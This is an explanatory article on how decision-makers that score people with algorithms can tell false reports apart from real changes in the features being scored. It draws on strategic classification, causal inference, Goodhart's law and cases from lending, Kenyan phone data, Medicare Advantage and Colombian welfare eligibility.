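# Misreporting or Real Change: How to Tell Them Apart When People and Organisations Are Scored by Algorithms

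## What is the difference between misreporting a feature and really changing it?

Many institutions now use algorithms to score people and organisations, and then act on the scores. A bank may use a score to decide whether to grant a loan, or a government to decide how much to pay an insurer. Those being scored usually have some idea of what raises their score, and a reason to raise it. Broadly, they can either submit false information or change what the information describes. The two are hard to tell apart because both change the institution's records in the same way. Research on distinguishing them draws on machine learning, economics and the statistics of cause and effect.

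In January, a loan applicant truthfully reports that she has no job, and the bank turns her down. In June she applies again and reports a job. Either she has found work or she has made the job up. In both cases, the bank's file shows "unemployed" in January and "employed" in June.

The applicant is the *agent*, the person or organisation that receives a score and can respond to the rule behind it. The bank is the *decision-maker*, which sets the rule and acts on the scores. The *true feature*, X*, is the applicant's actual employment status, which the bank often cannot see. The *reported feature*, X, is the employment status that the scoring rule receives. Both equal 1 for a job and 0 for none. A *downstream outcome*, Y, is a later variable that the true feature affects. Here, Y is whether the applicant pays her rent and phone bill on time over the following year. Y need not be the *target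 outcome*, which is what the score is meant to predict. The bank's target outcome is repayment of the new loan.

*Misreporting* means changing the reported feature while the true feature stays the same. *Genuine modification* means changing the true feature, so an honest report changes too.

| | True feature X* | Reported feature X |
|---|---|---|
| January | 0 | 0 |
| June, invented job | 0 | 1 |
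| June, real job | 1 | 1 |

Both terms come from Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification*. The conference version, *Disentangling misreporting from genuine adaptation in strategic settings*, uses "genuine adaptation" instead of "genuine modification". The definitions concern only the feature, so a real change can still have no effect on the target outcome.

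An agent can also combine the two responses. The applicant might find ten hours of work a week and report forty. An insurer with a million customers can improve the health of some and invent diagnoses for others in the same year. So the useful question about an organisation is usually what share of its reports is false.

### How strategic classification models the agent

The standard account of why agents change their features at all comes from Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, a paper that gave its name to a field. It describes a game between two players, Jury (the decision-maker) and Contestant (the agent). Jury moves first and publishes a rule f, which gives +1 (accept) or −1 (reject) to every possible set of features. Contestant starts with features x, sees the rule, and moves to whichever features y give the best balance of benefit and cost:

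Δ(x) = the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y)

Here c(x, y) is the cost of getting from x to y, and Δ(x) is Contestant's *best response*. Going from rejected (−1) to accepted (+1) is worth 2, so a rejected Contestant moves only if some accepted set of features costs less than 2 to reach, and then picks the one with the lowest cost.

Suppose the bank accepts anyone with a monthly income of $3,000 or more. Acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant and rejection is worth −1, and each $500 added to the applicant's income subtracts 1 from that value. Someone on $2,400 needs another $600, which subtracts 1.2. She ends up with 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, which is better than the −1 she gets by doing nothing, so she moves to $3,000. Someone on $1,900 needs another $1,100, which subtracts 2.2 and would leave him with −1.2, so he stays at $1,900.

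A bank that foresees this can raise its threshold. If an original income of $3,000 separates good borrowers from bad, the bank does best with a threshold just under $4,000, because almost exactly the people who started at $3,000 or above can afford to reach it. Hardt and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, a threshold shifted in this way can come as close as desired to the best achievable accuracy, given enough labelled examples. In this class, the cost of a move is the cost of the new position minus the cost of the old one, or zero if that difference is negative.

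In that result, Jury's rule is accurate when it accepts the Contestants whose *original* features deserved it, so the woman who went from $2,400 to $3,000 still counts as a $2,400 applicant. That makes sense if she invented the extra $600, but if she took a second job, the bank with the higher bar is refusing someone who now earns what it wanted. The model uses a single cost function for every change and doesn't distinguish real changes from false ones.

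Later authors have read the same model in incompatible ways. Hardt and colleagues open with parents who learn that the number of books at home predicts success at school and fill an attic with unread books. The books exist, and a parent who counts them for the admissions office is telling the truth, so this is genuine modification, even though it is pointless. Hardt and colleagues say explicitly that such behaviour is not dishonest. Yet in *Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification*, Estornell, Chen and colleagues describe strategic classification as the study of deception and give inflated income as their example. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) keep the benefit-minus-cost formula but treat each move as a real act, such as a job candidate writing more open-source software.

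The ambiguity remains in recent work. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) restates the model with one manipulation cost, while *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) uses closely related costs but assumes that a higher feature value never makes an agent less qualified and may make it more so. Anyone applying a result from this literature first has to check whether its author meant misreporting or real change.

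The direct repair is to give misreporting and real change separate costs. In the model of Estornell and colleagues, an agent with features x first chooses what to become, z, and then what to report, z′. The agent's payoff is the benefit of approval, minus the cost of really moving from x to z, minus the expected cost of reporting z′ when the truth is z. The expected cost of lying is the chance of an audit multiplied by what a caught liar loses, which is the loan and a fine. Suppose the loan is worth 10 to the applicant, the fine is 10, and really changing by taking a second job costs her 3. With a 10% chance of an audit, lying costs 0.1 × 20 = 2, so she lies. At 20%, lying costs 4, so she takes the job.

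In this model, the expected penalty for a lie does not grow with the size of the lie, whereas the burden of changing income in the earlier example grows with the size of the change. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020) defends this choice for settings such as tax filing and social services, where the risk of an audit describes the consequences of a false statement better than a limit on how far the features may move. Nobody in the model both lies and makes a real change, because an agent who is going to lie anyway can get the same approval without the effort of changing. The model therefore leaves out the applicant who works ten hours and reports forty, though people like her surely exist.

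### The causal picture

Costs help explain why an agent picks one response over the other. They are less useful to a bank trying to tell which one a given applicant picked, because the bank rarely knows what a lie or a job would cost her. The bank can instead ask what else should follow if the job is real, which is a question about cause and effect.

A *causal graph* is a diagram with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to what it directly affects. Miller and colleagues draw an arrow from one variable to another when the first is an input to the equation that determines the second. A variable's *descendants* are all the variables you can reach by following arrows forward from it. If employment brings in wages, and wages let a tenant pay rent on time, then paying rent on time is a descendant of employment.

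An *intervention* sets a variable to some value, overriding its usual causes and leaving the other equations unchanged. If a job scheme places the applicant in work, that is an intervention on X*, whereas ticking "employed" on the form regardless of the facts is an intervention on X. The two definitions given earlier are therefore interventions at different points of the graph.

*Potential outcomes* are the values that Y would take under each setting of a variable. For the applicant, Y(1) is whether she would pay her bills on time if she had a job, and Y(0) is whether she would do so if she had none. The effect of the job on her is the difference between the two. Nobody can observe both, because she either has the job or lacks it. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* (Bulbulia, 2024) explains this difficulty, which is usually called the fundamental problem of causal inference. Researchers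 therefore estimate average effects over groups.

Even averages can mislead when there is a *confounder*, a variable that affects both the feature and the outcome. For example, education may help people find work and, separately, help them keep up with their bills. The difference between employed and unemployed applicants would then include some of the effect of education as well as any effect of having a job. Comparing people with the same education removes this distortion, but not distortions from confounders that nobody measured.

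A quantity is *identifiable* if an unlimited supply of the available kind of data, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it exactly. The share of applicants who *report* a job is identifiable from a bank's application forms, but the share who *have* one is not, however many forms the bank collects, unless it assumes that everyone is honest. Whether a quantity is identifiable is a separate question from sample size and has to be settled first.

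In the graph for the loan case, an arrow runs from actual employment (X*) to reported employment (X), because an honest report follows the facts. Another runs from X* to payment of bills (Y), because applicants use their wages to pay bills. Education has arrows to both X* and Y. There is no arrow from X to Y, since writing "employed" on a form doesn't give the applicant money. Genuine modification acts on X* or on something upstream of it, such as a training course, while misreporting acts on X alone. Getting a real job therefore changes the report and, on average, the payment of bills, whereas inventing one changes only the report. The estimator of Zapzalka and colleagues relies on this difference.

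Their simulated loan data show the same graph as equations. The applicants' ages, education and so on come from a real credit card dataset, but the fraud is artificial. By default, being one of the strategic applicants raises the probability of really having a job by 30 percentage points, which is the genuine modification. Having a job raises the probability of the later outcome by 40 points. The report then follows the rule

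X = X* + A × (1 − X*) × B

where A is 1 for strategic applicants and 0 for the others, and B is a biased coin that comes up 1 with a probability the researchers choose. Someone with a job always reports it. A strategic applicant without one claims to have one whenever the coin says so. The equation for Y contains X* and not X, so a hundred real jobs produce about forty extra occurrences of the outcome and a hundred invented ones produce none.

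Statisticians have long drawn graphs like this to represent unintentional errors in data. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 3*, defines measurement error as a mismatch between the true state of a variable and its reported state, such as when a lost record shifts someone's birthday by a day. Misreporting is measurement error that someone introduces on purpose, so it tends to shift the reported value in whichever direction the rule rewards.

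Leaving out the arrow from X to Y assumes that the report does not affect the outcome, which can be false. If the false report gets the applicant her loan and she uses the loan to pay her rent, the report has affected Y through the bank's decision. The assumption is safer if the bank uses an outcome that its decision cannot affect, such as the payment of bills that fall due before it decides.

### What the decision-maker stands to lose

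In *To Give or Not to Give?*, Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2025) model a bank that sees only applicants' reports. The bank gains 1 for each repaid loan and loses 1 for each default. In this model, a real change alters an applicant's chance of repaying, but a misreport does not.

Suppose unemployed applicants repay 40% of the time and employed ones 80%, and the bank gains 1 from each repaid loan and loses 1 on each default. It then loses 0.2 on the average loan to an unemployed person and gains 0.6 on the average loan to an employed one. If a hundred unemployed people come back in June reporting new jobs, the bank gains 60 by approving them if all the jobs are real and loses 20 if all are invented. It breaks even when three quarters are invented, so it needs to know the proportion of false reports to decide whether to change its rule, and knowing only that *some* applicants lie helps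 rather little.

Applicants also lose out when a lender can't tell misreporting from real change. A bank can tell refused applicants what would get them accepted next time, and both sides gain if they act on the advice. But applicants can also use the advice to lie, particularly once people start sharing it on forums. Chen and colleagues show that a self-interested lender will often withhold the advice from most or all applicants. This closes off honest routes to approval, pushes more people towards lying, and often harms disadvantaged groups most.

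The sums are larger for organisations. In Medicare Advantage, a US programme in which private insurers cover older people at public expense, the government pays more for patients whose records show them to be sicker. Zapzalka and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 billion in overpayments from exaggerated diagnoses. Insurers reply that their diagnosis rates differ because they give better care and find illnesses that go undiagnosed in the government's own plan. If the insurers are right, recovering the money would penalise them for giving sick patients the attention that the payments were meant to encourage.

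## Does a real change always improve what the score is meant to measure?

Suppose the bank checks and confirms that the applicant has found a job. She may still be no more likely to repay the loan, because the job lasts only three weeks or barely covers her bus fare. The bank has learned that the true feature changed, but not whether the target outcome did. People often confuse these two questions because they have the same answer in familiar examples, where a real job usually helps someone repay a loan and an invented one doesn't.

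A response is an *improvement* if it makes the target outcome better, and *gaming* if it raises the score without doing so. Lying to get a better score is normally gaming, but so are many responses that involve no lie.

| Response | True feature | Target outcome | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant invents a job | Same | Repayment no likelier | Misreporting and gaming |
| An applicant finds steady work | Changed | Repayment likelier | Genuine modification and improvement |
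| Parents fill an attic with unread books | Changed | Child does no better at school | Genuine modification and gaming |
| A family gives up food stamps to look less risky | Changed | Child possibly worse off | Genuine modification and gaming |

The food stamps example comes from the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, whose argument Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) cite in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* If a child-welfare agency's risk score includes a family's past use of public services, families may avoid those services for fear of looking dangerous.

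It can be hard to guess which row a case belongs in. An employer who rewards punctuality may well get punctual workers. Miller and colleagues cite evidence that these workers don't get more done, although it sounds plausible that they would.

### Phone calls in Nairobi

Many Kenyans borrow through phone apps that set the size of a loan using data on how the borrower uses the phone. By one estimate, 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding in 2018. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2018, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*) built a similar app to see how people respond to this kind of scoring. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi to keep it on their phones for about 16 weeks. The app logged data such as calls, texts, location and battery level, which gave the researchers over 1,000 features per person. Financial regulations prevented them from lending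 to their subjects, so they paid cash rewards instead.

The rewards changed from week to week, and the researchers assigned them at random. In control weeks, participants got a flat payment whatever they did. In other weeks they earned money for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call, up to 250 shillings. Towards the end, some participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted from their phone use that they had a high income.

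Participants' actual behaviour changed. Each extra US cent per text led them to send about 24.5 more texts a week, while an extra cent for each person they called during working hours raised the number of people they called then by only about 0.5. The app recorded texts and calls directly rather than asking participants to report them.

For the high-income reward, the researchers fitted a standard formula to the control weeks. It paid 0.625 cents for each outgoing call and 0.065 cents for each incoming text, and deducted 0.395 cents for each outgoing text. Participants who knew about the reward but not the formula showed no clear change in behaviour. Those who saw the formula made about 14 more calls a week, though this estimate is significant only at the 10% level. The changes in their texting were too noisy to distinguish from zero.

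Björkegren and colleagues assumed that each person's income was fixed and didn't measure it again after the challenges. That assumption seems safe for a challenge that ran from Wednesday to Tuesday, since fourteen extra phone calls are unlikely to raise anyone's income that quickly. It would be less safe over a year, because a trader who calls more customers might sell more.

If incomes stayed the same, the extra calls only made the payments less accurate. With the standard formula made public, the typical gap between what people received and what they should have received given their actual income was $3.68. The researchers also tested an adjusted formula, designed to allow for people's responses, which ignored incoming texts and cut the penalty for outgoing texts to 0.107 cents. With this formula, the gap was $3.48, about 5% lower. This comparison uses only 90 participant-weeks for one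 formula and 74 for the other. Across all the traits in the experiment, publishing the formula made the standard version 17% less accurate and the adjusted version 6% less accurate.

### Goodhart's law

The number of calls was a *proxy* for income, a measurable feature used in place of what the decision-maker cares about. Under *Goodhart's law*, proxies tend to get worse once people have a reason to raise them. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed in the 1970s that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar form: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

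A proxy can lose information when some people can change their behaviour more easily than others. Suppose high earners make 60 calls a week and low earners make 40, so a cutoff of 50 separates them. If everyone adds 10 calls, a cutoff of 60 separates them just as well. But if half of the low earners have free evenings and add 20 calls each, while nobody else changes, those low earners also make 60 calls and no cutoff separates them from the high earners. In Nairobi, Björkegren and colleagues estimated that someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to alter their phone use as someone at the 10th.

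Differences in ability can also help when the people who find it easiest to raise the proxy are the ones the decision-maker is looking for, because their response makes them easier to spot. Goodhart's law is therefore a tendency with exceptions. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) classifies cases by what happens to the real goal when only proxy values above a cutoff are considered and the cutoff is raised. In the benign case, the proxy stays informative and the average value of the goal climbs towards its maximum, whereas in the strong case the goal falls towards its minimum.

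That classification applies however the proxy rises. Invented phone calls and real but pointless ones would do the same damage to a lender's formula, so a proxy that has stopped working isn't evidence that anybody lied.

### Improvement as the effect of a rule

To define improvement precisely, Miller and colleagues treat exposure to a scoring rule like exposure to a drug. Write T for the target outcome. The improvement that a rule f induces is

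I(f) = average T when people respond to f − average T without f

Both averages cover the same people. If I(f) is above zero, the rule incentivises improvement. Otherwise, in the paper's terminology, it incentivises gaming. Gaming is therefore a property of a rule and a population, although the paper also gives a version for people with particular features. A rule that makes ninety people slightly better and ten people worse can still count as incentivising improvement. A lottery that nobody can influence has I(f) = 0, so by this definition it incentivises gaming, which is an odd description.

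Once everyone faces the rule, nobody can observe the second average, so the fundamental problem of causal inference applies here too.

A tempting shortcut is to check whether the rule uses features that cause the target outcome. Miller and colleagues give an example in which this check fails. In terms of a software company that is hiring, let practice cause ability, and let ability cause a score on a coding test:

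ability = practice + noise

test score = ability + noise

The company looks only at the test score. A higher score doesn't make anyone a better engineer, so the score is a non-causal feature. A candidate chooses how much to change her practice (p) and her score (s), and as in the best-response model she maximises benefit minus cost:

s − ½ (C11 p² + 2 C12 p s + C22 s²)

C11 and C22 set how quickly the effort needed for each change grows, and C12 sets how the two changes interact. If C12 is negative, making both changes together takes less effort than the sum of making each alone, perhaps because practice makes the test easier to prepare for. Miller and colleagues fix C11 × C22 − C12² at 1, so the best choice is p = −C12 and s = C11. Ability rises one for one with practice, so it also improves by −C12.

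| C11 | C12 | C22 | Change in practice | Change in score | Change in ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | −0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | +1.25 | +0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 1.25 | +0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | +1.25 | −0.5 |

With C12 = −0.5, the candidate's benefit is 1.25 and her cost is 0.625, so she gains 0.625. She could gain at most 0.5 by raising her score alone, so she practises. The company gets a better engineer even though its rule uses only a non-causal feature, but her score still rises by more than her ability does. With C12 = 0 the same rule produces no improvement, and with C12 = +0.5 it makes her a worse engineer, as might happen if drilling on old test questions took up the time she used to spend programming.

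The zero in the middle row depends on the further assumption that the candidate picks her score directly and ignores any help from practice. *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (Yan, Gupta and Lipton, 2023) includes the effect of practice on the score. Each unit of ability adds α units to the score, and the candidate divides a fixed budget between practice (p) and raising the score directly (s), which together use p² + s² of the budget. The two efforts don't interact, but she still practises, in the ratio p/s = α.

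With a budget of 10 and an α of 3, she puts 3 units into practice and 1 into raising her score directly. Her ability rises by 3, close to the maximum of about 3.16. If α is one third, the amounts swap and her ability rises by only 1. This may be why universities rely on recommendation letters. A letter doesn't cause research ability, but an applicant can't easily change what a professor writes, and doing better research may be the easiest way to get a better letter.

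### Why good incentives need causal knowledge

People who contribute a lot to open-source software tend to be skilled engineers. This could be because contributing builds skill or because skilled people contribute more. Only in the first case would an extra contribution make someone more skilled. *Orienting* a causal graph means working out which way each arrow points when you know only which variables are directly linked. Observational data alone generally can't determine these directions.

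Miller and colleagues prove that finding rules that induce improvement is at least as hard as orienting the graph. Suppose a procedure takes data and a cost function and returns a rule that induces improvement, or "fail" if there is no such rule. We can then take any two linked variables, A and B, make B the target outcome, and set the costs so that changing A is free while changing anything else costs more than any score could be worth.

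If A causes B, some change in A will raise B on average, so the procedure returns a rule. If B causes A, no change in A can affect B, so it returns "fail". A can't affect B indirectly either, because that would create a loop in the graph, which the theorem excludes. The result therefore gives the direction of the arrow. Each link takes one run, so a graph with twenty links takes twenty.

The proof needs a procedure that works for every target and cost function, including artificial ones like these. A company with one target and one pool of candidates may need to know much less. The theorem also assumes that the links are already known, that there are no hidden confounders, and that changing a cause can always raise the average of its effect. The last assumption fails if, for example, T equals A multiplied by a random number that averages zero. A large A then makes extreme values of T more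 likely in both directions, but changing A never changes T's average.

Miller and colleagues say that these are not "hardness results per se", since experiments or background knowledge can supply the missing causal directions. Yan and colleagues use the scoring rules as the experiments, with a firm rewarding one feature at a time and observing what else changes. For a broad class of cost functions, a firm with n features can recover the whole causal graph after n rules. If all the relationships and cost functions are linear, it can even find the best available trade-offs between accuracy and improvement without learning the graph, so causal knowledge isn't always necessary. But the firm does need to measure the target outcome after each round, and a university that selects for research ability might wait years to do that.

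### When honest effort is worth it

Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the decision-maker already knows which actions it wants from agents, and ask when a scoring rule can get them to take those actions. Miller and colleagues point out that knowing which actions to want is itself causal knowledge.

In the model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions, and the decision-maker sees only the features those actions produce. In the main example, a student can study, cheat on the test, or look up homework answers online. Studying raises both the test mark and the homework mark, while each kind of cheating raises only one of them.

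Suppose an hour of studying adds 3 points to both the test and homework marks, while an hour of cheating on either one adds 4 points to that mark alone. If the grade depends only on the test, an hour of cheating on it raises the grade by 4 points and an hour of studying raises it by 3, so the student cheats. If the test and homework count equally, studying still adds 3 points but cheating adds only 2, so the student studies. Studying raises the grade at least as much as cheating whenever the test's weight is between 25% and 75%.

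Now suppose cheating adds 8 points an hour. The student can match the gains from an hour of study with 22.5 minutes of each kind of cheating, which leaves 15 minutes to spare, so no choice of weights will make her study. More generally, if an agent can swap the wanted effort for other effort and end up with better features, no sensible rule can prevent it. Otherwise, a weighted sum of the features is enough to induce the wanted effort.

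In this model, gaming is any effort the decision-maker doesn't want. That includes both copying answers and learning the quirks of a test format, so the model doesn't help separate false reports from real but useless changes. It also assumes that agents understand the rule. But *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) lets them be unsure about the rule or about what causes what, which fits the Nairobi participants who hardly responded until they saw the formula.

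Honest effort has a lasting benefit that a single round of scoring leaves out. In *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026) model an agent who faces repeated tests and can mix real improvement with faking. Faking takes less effort and raises the observed feature just as much, so in a one-off test the agent always fakes. Over many tests, improving also saves her effort later because she keeps some of the skill, whereas faking doesn't help with the next test. The effective effort of improving therefore falls to (1 − βγ) times its original level, where β is how much she values the next period relative to this one and γ is the share of the skill she retains.

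If β is 0.9 and γ is 0.8, an improvement that costs 10 effectively costs 2.8. She will never improve if faking costs 2, but a well-designed sequence of tests can get her to improve if faking costs 4. When passing brings extra help with learning, a test that is too easy can lead her to improve partway and fake the rest, while one that is too hard leads her to fake or give up. In this model, "gaming" means faking the appearance of a qualification, which is close to misreporting, and any real change counts as improvement. The model therefore leaves out real changes that don't improve what the score is meant to measure, such as parents filling an attic with books nobody reads.

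### Accuracy, improvement and welfare

A decision-maker may care about accurate predictions, better outcomes, or the welfare of the people it scores. Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, argue that earlier work confused the possibility that outcomes change with the goal of improving them. Any change in outcomes, good or bad, can make a prediction wrong.

Features can be causal, meaning they affect the outcome, or correlative, meaning they are linked to it only through unobserved causes. Only changes to causal features alter the outcome, and not always for the better. One experiment used a real spam dataset with simulated responses, and was set up so that increasing one causal feature helped within the range of the original data but hurt beyond it. A method that ignored causal effects pushed users past that range, turning 7.2% of cases from positive to negative.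 Its accuracy appeared to be 91.2% when judged by the old outcomes, but was actually 84.0%.

Better outcomes can also leave users worse off overall. On a card-fraud dataset, again with simulated responses, Horowitz and Rosenfeld's method gave a net 12.2% of users better outcomes, compared with 0.3% under ordinary training, and raised accuracy from 66.7% to 87.8%. But average welfare, meaning the benefit to users minus their costs on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.25 to −0.65 because the costs of changing were so high.

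Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, find conditions under which users benefit. They also separate causal features from the rest. In their loan example, income affects repayment, while education only predicts it because both depend on social background. A borrower who improves her education instead of her income gets the loan and then defaults, which hurts both her and the bank. If default hurts enough, borrowers as a group gain when the bank adopts a stricter rule that moves some of them from gaming to improvement. In one of their examples, this happens even though default harms a borrower less than approval benefits her. These results come from proofs and simulations, so we don't yet know how often real lenders meet the conditions.

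Dividing features in advance requires knowledge that many decision-makers lack. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* instead assumes that the relationship between features and outcomes in the old data still holds after people change their features. Suppose 100 people, each with a 40% chance of a good outcome, change their features to values for which the old data show a 55% chance. On average, 40 would have had good outcomes anyway, 15 have good outcomes because of the change, and 45 still have bad outcomes despite their better features. Gaming and improvement therefore happen together, in proportions that depend on how far people move.

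This is convenient, but it assumes away the main difficulty. Applied to the Nairobi phones, it would mean that ringing more people raises your income, because people who rang more people had higher incomes in the control weeks. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues defend the model for skills and substantive credentials, where it is more believable. Their simulations can't test it, though. On one US income dataset, 2,310 of the 2,640 simulated people who responded to the rule improved, but the simulation drew their new outcomes from the relationship that the model assumes. They leave to future work causal models that separate genuine improvement from gaming.

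### Three hard cases

The education researcher Daniel Koretz, whom Kleinberg and Raghavan quote, lists seven kinds of test preparation: working harder, working more effectively, teaching more, reallocation, alignment, coaching and cheating. Supporters of high-stakes tests hope that teachers will do the first three. A teacher who corrects pupils' answer sheets after the exam is misreporting. Coaching is harder to classify, because a pupil who learns to rule out implausible options really does answer more questions correctly but may not know any more algebra.

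If the true feature is "questions the pupil can answer correctly", coaching is a genuine modification, but it is still gaming if the target outcome is knowledge of algebra. If the true feature is "algebra the pupil knows", coaching raises the reported feature but not the true one, which counts as misreporting even though nobody has lied. An analyst must therefore define the feature exactly before counting false reports. Even then, pupils with equal gains in score may not have made equal gains in ability. Yan and colleagues note that practising the maths section of the GRE, an American test for graduate admissions, may improve only the GRE score, while taking maths courses can improve both the score and research ability.

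Miller and colleagues mention job candidates who polish their CVs instead of writing more software. Inventing a previous employer would be misreporting. Rewording a true account to score better is gaming if the target outcome is engineering skill, because the candidate is no more skilled than before. If a candidate adds "Python", a language she has known for years but forgot to list, her score rises while her skill stays the same, so by the definition this is gaming too. Yet the company now has a more accurate picture of her and may make a better decision. Horowitz and Rosenfeld argue that whether the outcome improved is a separate question from whether the prediction improved.

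A patient has had diabetes for years, but last year's insurance records left it out. This year, the insurer records it. The true feature is 1 in both years, while the reported feature goes from 0 to 1. This change corrects a false record, so it can't be misreporting. But it would count as misreporting if we read the definition "changing the reported feature while the true feature stays the same" literally, so the definition must cover only changes that make the report false. The misreporting rate already excludes this patient, because it is the share of patients recorded as having a condition who don't have it.

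Asking whether the insurer is gaming or improving doesn't help much either. The payment score should predict what the patient's care will cost, and writing down an old diagnosis doesn't by itself change that cost. The government wants the score to match the cost and doesn't want the cost to rise, so it is unclear which direction of change in the cost would count as "improvement". The government needs to know whether the patient has diabetes.

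## Why do the reported data alone not tell the two apart?

The bank has a similar problem, because it needs to know how many of its applicants really have jobs. Suppose it gets 1,000 applications a year. At first it ignores employment, so nobody has a reason to lie about it, and 200 applicants (20%) have a job. Then it introduces a scoring rule that rewards having a job. The next year, 400 applicants (40%) report having one.

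If nobody who has a job hides it, any of these could have happened:

| Really employed | Invented jobs | Reported jobs | Misreporting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 400 | 0% |
| 320 | 80 | 400 | 20% |
| 260 | 140 | 400 | 35% |
| 200 | 200 | 400 | 50% |

The increase is entirely real in the top row and entirely false in the bottom row. The misreporting rate in the bottom row is only 50% because it is a share of all 400 reported jobs, including the 200 expected from the year before. It could be higher if real employment has fallen.

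The bank's forms look the same in every row, so any calculation that uses only the forms gives the same answer in every row and can be right in at most one. Zapzalka and colleagues therefore say that the misreporting rate is not identifiable from the reported data.

The bank can narrow the possibilities by assuming an upper limit on the number of false answers. *Skip sequencing* (2008), a paper on questionnaire design, takes this approach, treating reported answers as a mixture of correct answers and errors. If at most 50 of the 1,000 applicants invented a job, then at least 350 are employed. But the bank can't get the figure of 50 from the forms.

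Researchers sometimes also assume that errors are unrelated to the true answer. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) calls data "contaminated" when this holds and "corrupted" when it may not. The assumption might be reasonable for typing mistakes, but not for loan applications, where only people without a job gain by claiming one.

### Adding repayment

Suppose the bank also finds out who repays an earlier loan, whose last instalment is due before the bank makes its decision. Of the 400 applicants who report a job, 288 repay (72%). Of the 600 who don't, 240 repay (40%). The gap between the two repayment rates is 0.32.

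For simplicity, assume that people with and without jobs are otherwise alike, and that those who falsely report having a job repay as often as others without jobs. If all 400 reports are honest, having a job raises the chance of repayment from 40% to 72%, so its true effect is 0.32.

But perhaps 80 of the reports are false, and a job really raises the chance of repayment to 80%. Then 256 of the 320 employed applicants repay, and so do 32 of the 80 who invented a job. That makes 288 again. The true effect is now 0.40, and the false reports have diluted it to 0.32. Under these assumptions,

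observed gap = true effect × (1 − misreporting rate)

The bank knows the left-hand side but neither of the quantities on the right. A true effect of 0.50 with 36% of the reports false would also fit.

People without a job repay 40% of the time and a repayment rate cannot exceed 100%, so the true effect is at most 0.60 and the misreporting rate at most about 47%. That eliminates the bottom row of the table, but a range from 0% to 47% is still too wide to be much use. van Hasselt and Bollinger (2012), in *Binary misclassification and identification in regression models*, study this problem more generally. When a yes-or-no variable contains errors, its effect on an outcome is only *partially identified*, which means that even unlimited data would only narrow it to a range.

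The bank could solve the equation if it learned the true effect from another source, such as clean data from before the rule. If the effect were 0.40, the misreporting rate would be 20%. Zapzalka and colleagues use both values as defaults in their simulated loan data.

### Comparing reported rates

Comparing the reported rate with the old one is simpler, but it gives the right answer only in the bottom row of the table. Because the rate rose from 20% to 40%, the bank might conclude that half of the reported jobs are false. If 320 applicants are really employed, the true misreporting rate is 20%, and the bank would be counting 120 real jobs as lies.

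Zapzalka and colleagues show where this goes wrong. The misreporting rate equals

(reported rate − true rate now) ÷ reported rate

and the comparison replaces the true rate now with the true rate in the clean data. The two are equal only if nothing real has changed.

The comparison can also miss lies. Suppose 200 of an insurer's 1,000 patients would normally have a certain illness. The insurer prevents 50 of these cases and invents 50 others. It still reports 200 cases, so the comparison shows nothing wrong, although a quarter of the reported cases are false.

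The people being compared may differ too. Once people learn that the bank favours applicants with jobs, more people with jobs may apply, and the reported employment rate could double without anyone lying or finding work. Comparing two agents in the same year avoids changes over time, but the people each agent reports on may still differ. In an example from Zapzalka and colleagues, people who care a lot about price prefer private insurers and are less likely to have chronic conditions. Private insurers should then report less illness than the government's own plan, so if they report the same amount, some of it may be invented.

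Comparing people of the same age, education and so on removes the differences that the bank has measured, including some that may reflect real changes. In some of the simulations by Zapzalka and colleagues, applicants get more education, which helps them find work. Comparing applicants with equal education leaves out the jobs they gained that way, but still counts any jobs they find by other means as false.

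### Looking for unusual records

Fraud detection software often learns what normal records look like and flags the ones that don't fit. This works when false records look strange, but an invented job can look ordinary.

In the case where 80 of the 400 reported jobs are false, 112 people report a job and then fail to repay. The bank might suspect them of lying, but only 48 invented their job. The other 64 have real jobs and defaulted anyway. If the bank accuses all 112, it is wrong more often than right, and it misses the 32 people who invented a job and repaid.

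More information about each applicant helps only if the bank can see some difference between people who lie about their jobs and people whose jobs are real. In the simulated loan data, the two groups mostly looked alike, and the detector that Zapzalka and colleagues tried gave about the same estimate no matter how many reports were false. An unusual report can also be true, since a 19-year-old who reports a well-paid job may have one.

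### Heaping at a cut-off in Colombia

When a benefit depends on which side of a cut-off a score falls, an analyst can check whether suspiciously many cases fall just on the qualifying side, a pattern economists call *bunching*. According to *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022), bunching is compelling evidence of "*some* behavioral response", provided that the scores would otherwise have been spread smoothly, but that response could be a lie or a real change.

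In the 1990s, Colombia began giving families a poverty score from 0 (poorest) to 100, based on their answers about their home, utilities, education, income and household members. In urban areas, families scoring 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. Municipal officials ran the interviews and processed the answers. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied the records of about 18 million people from 1994 to 2003.

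In the early years, there was no clear jump in the number of people at the cut-off score of 47. Some time after July 1997, the national planning agency explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, many more people scored just below the cut-off than just above it, and the difference grew.

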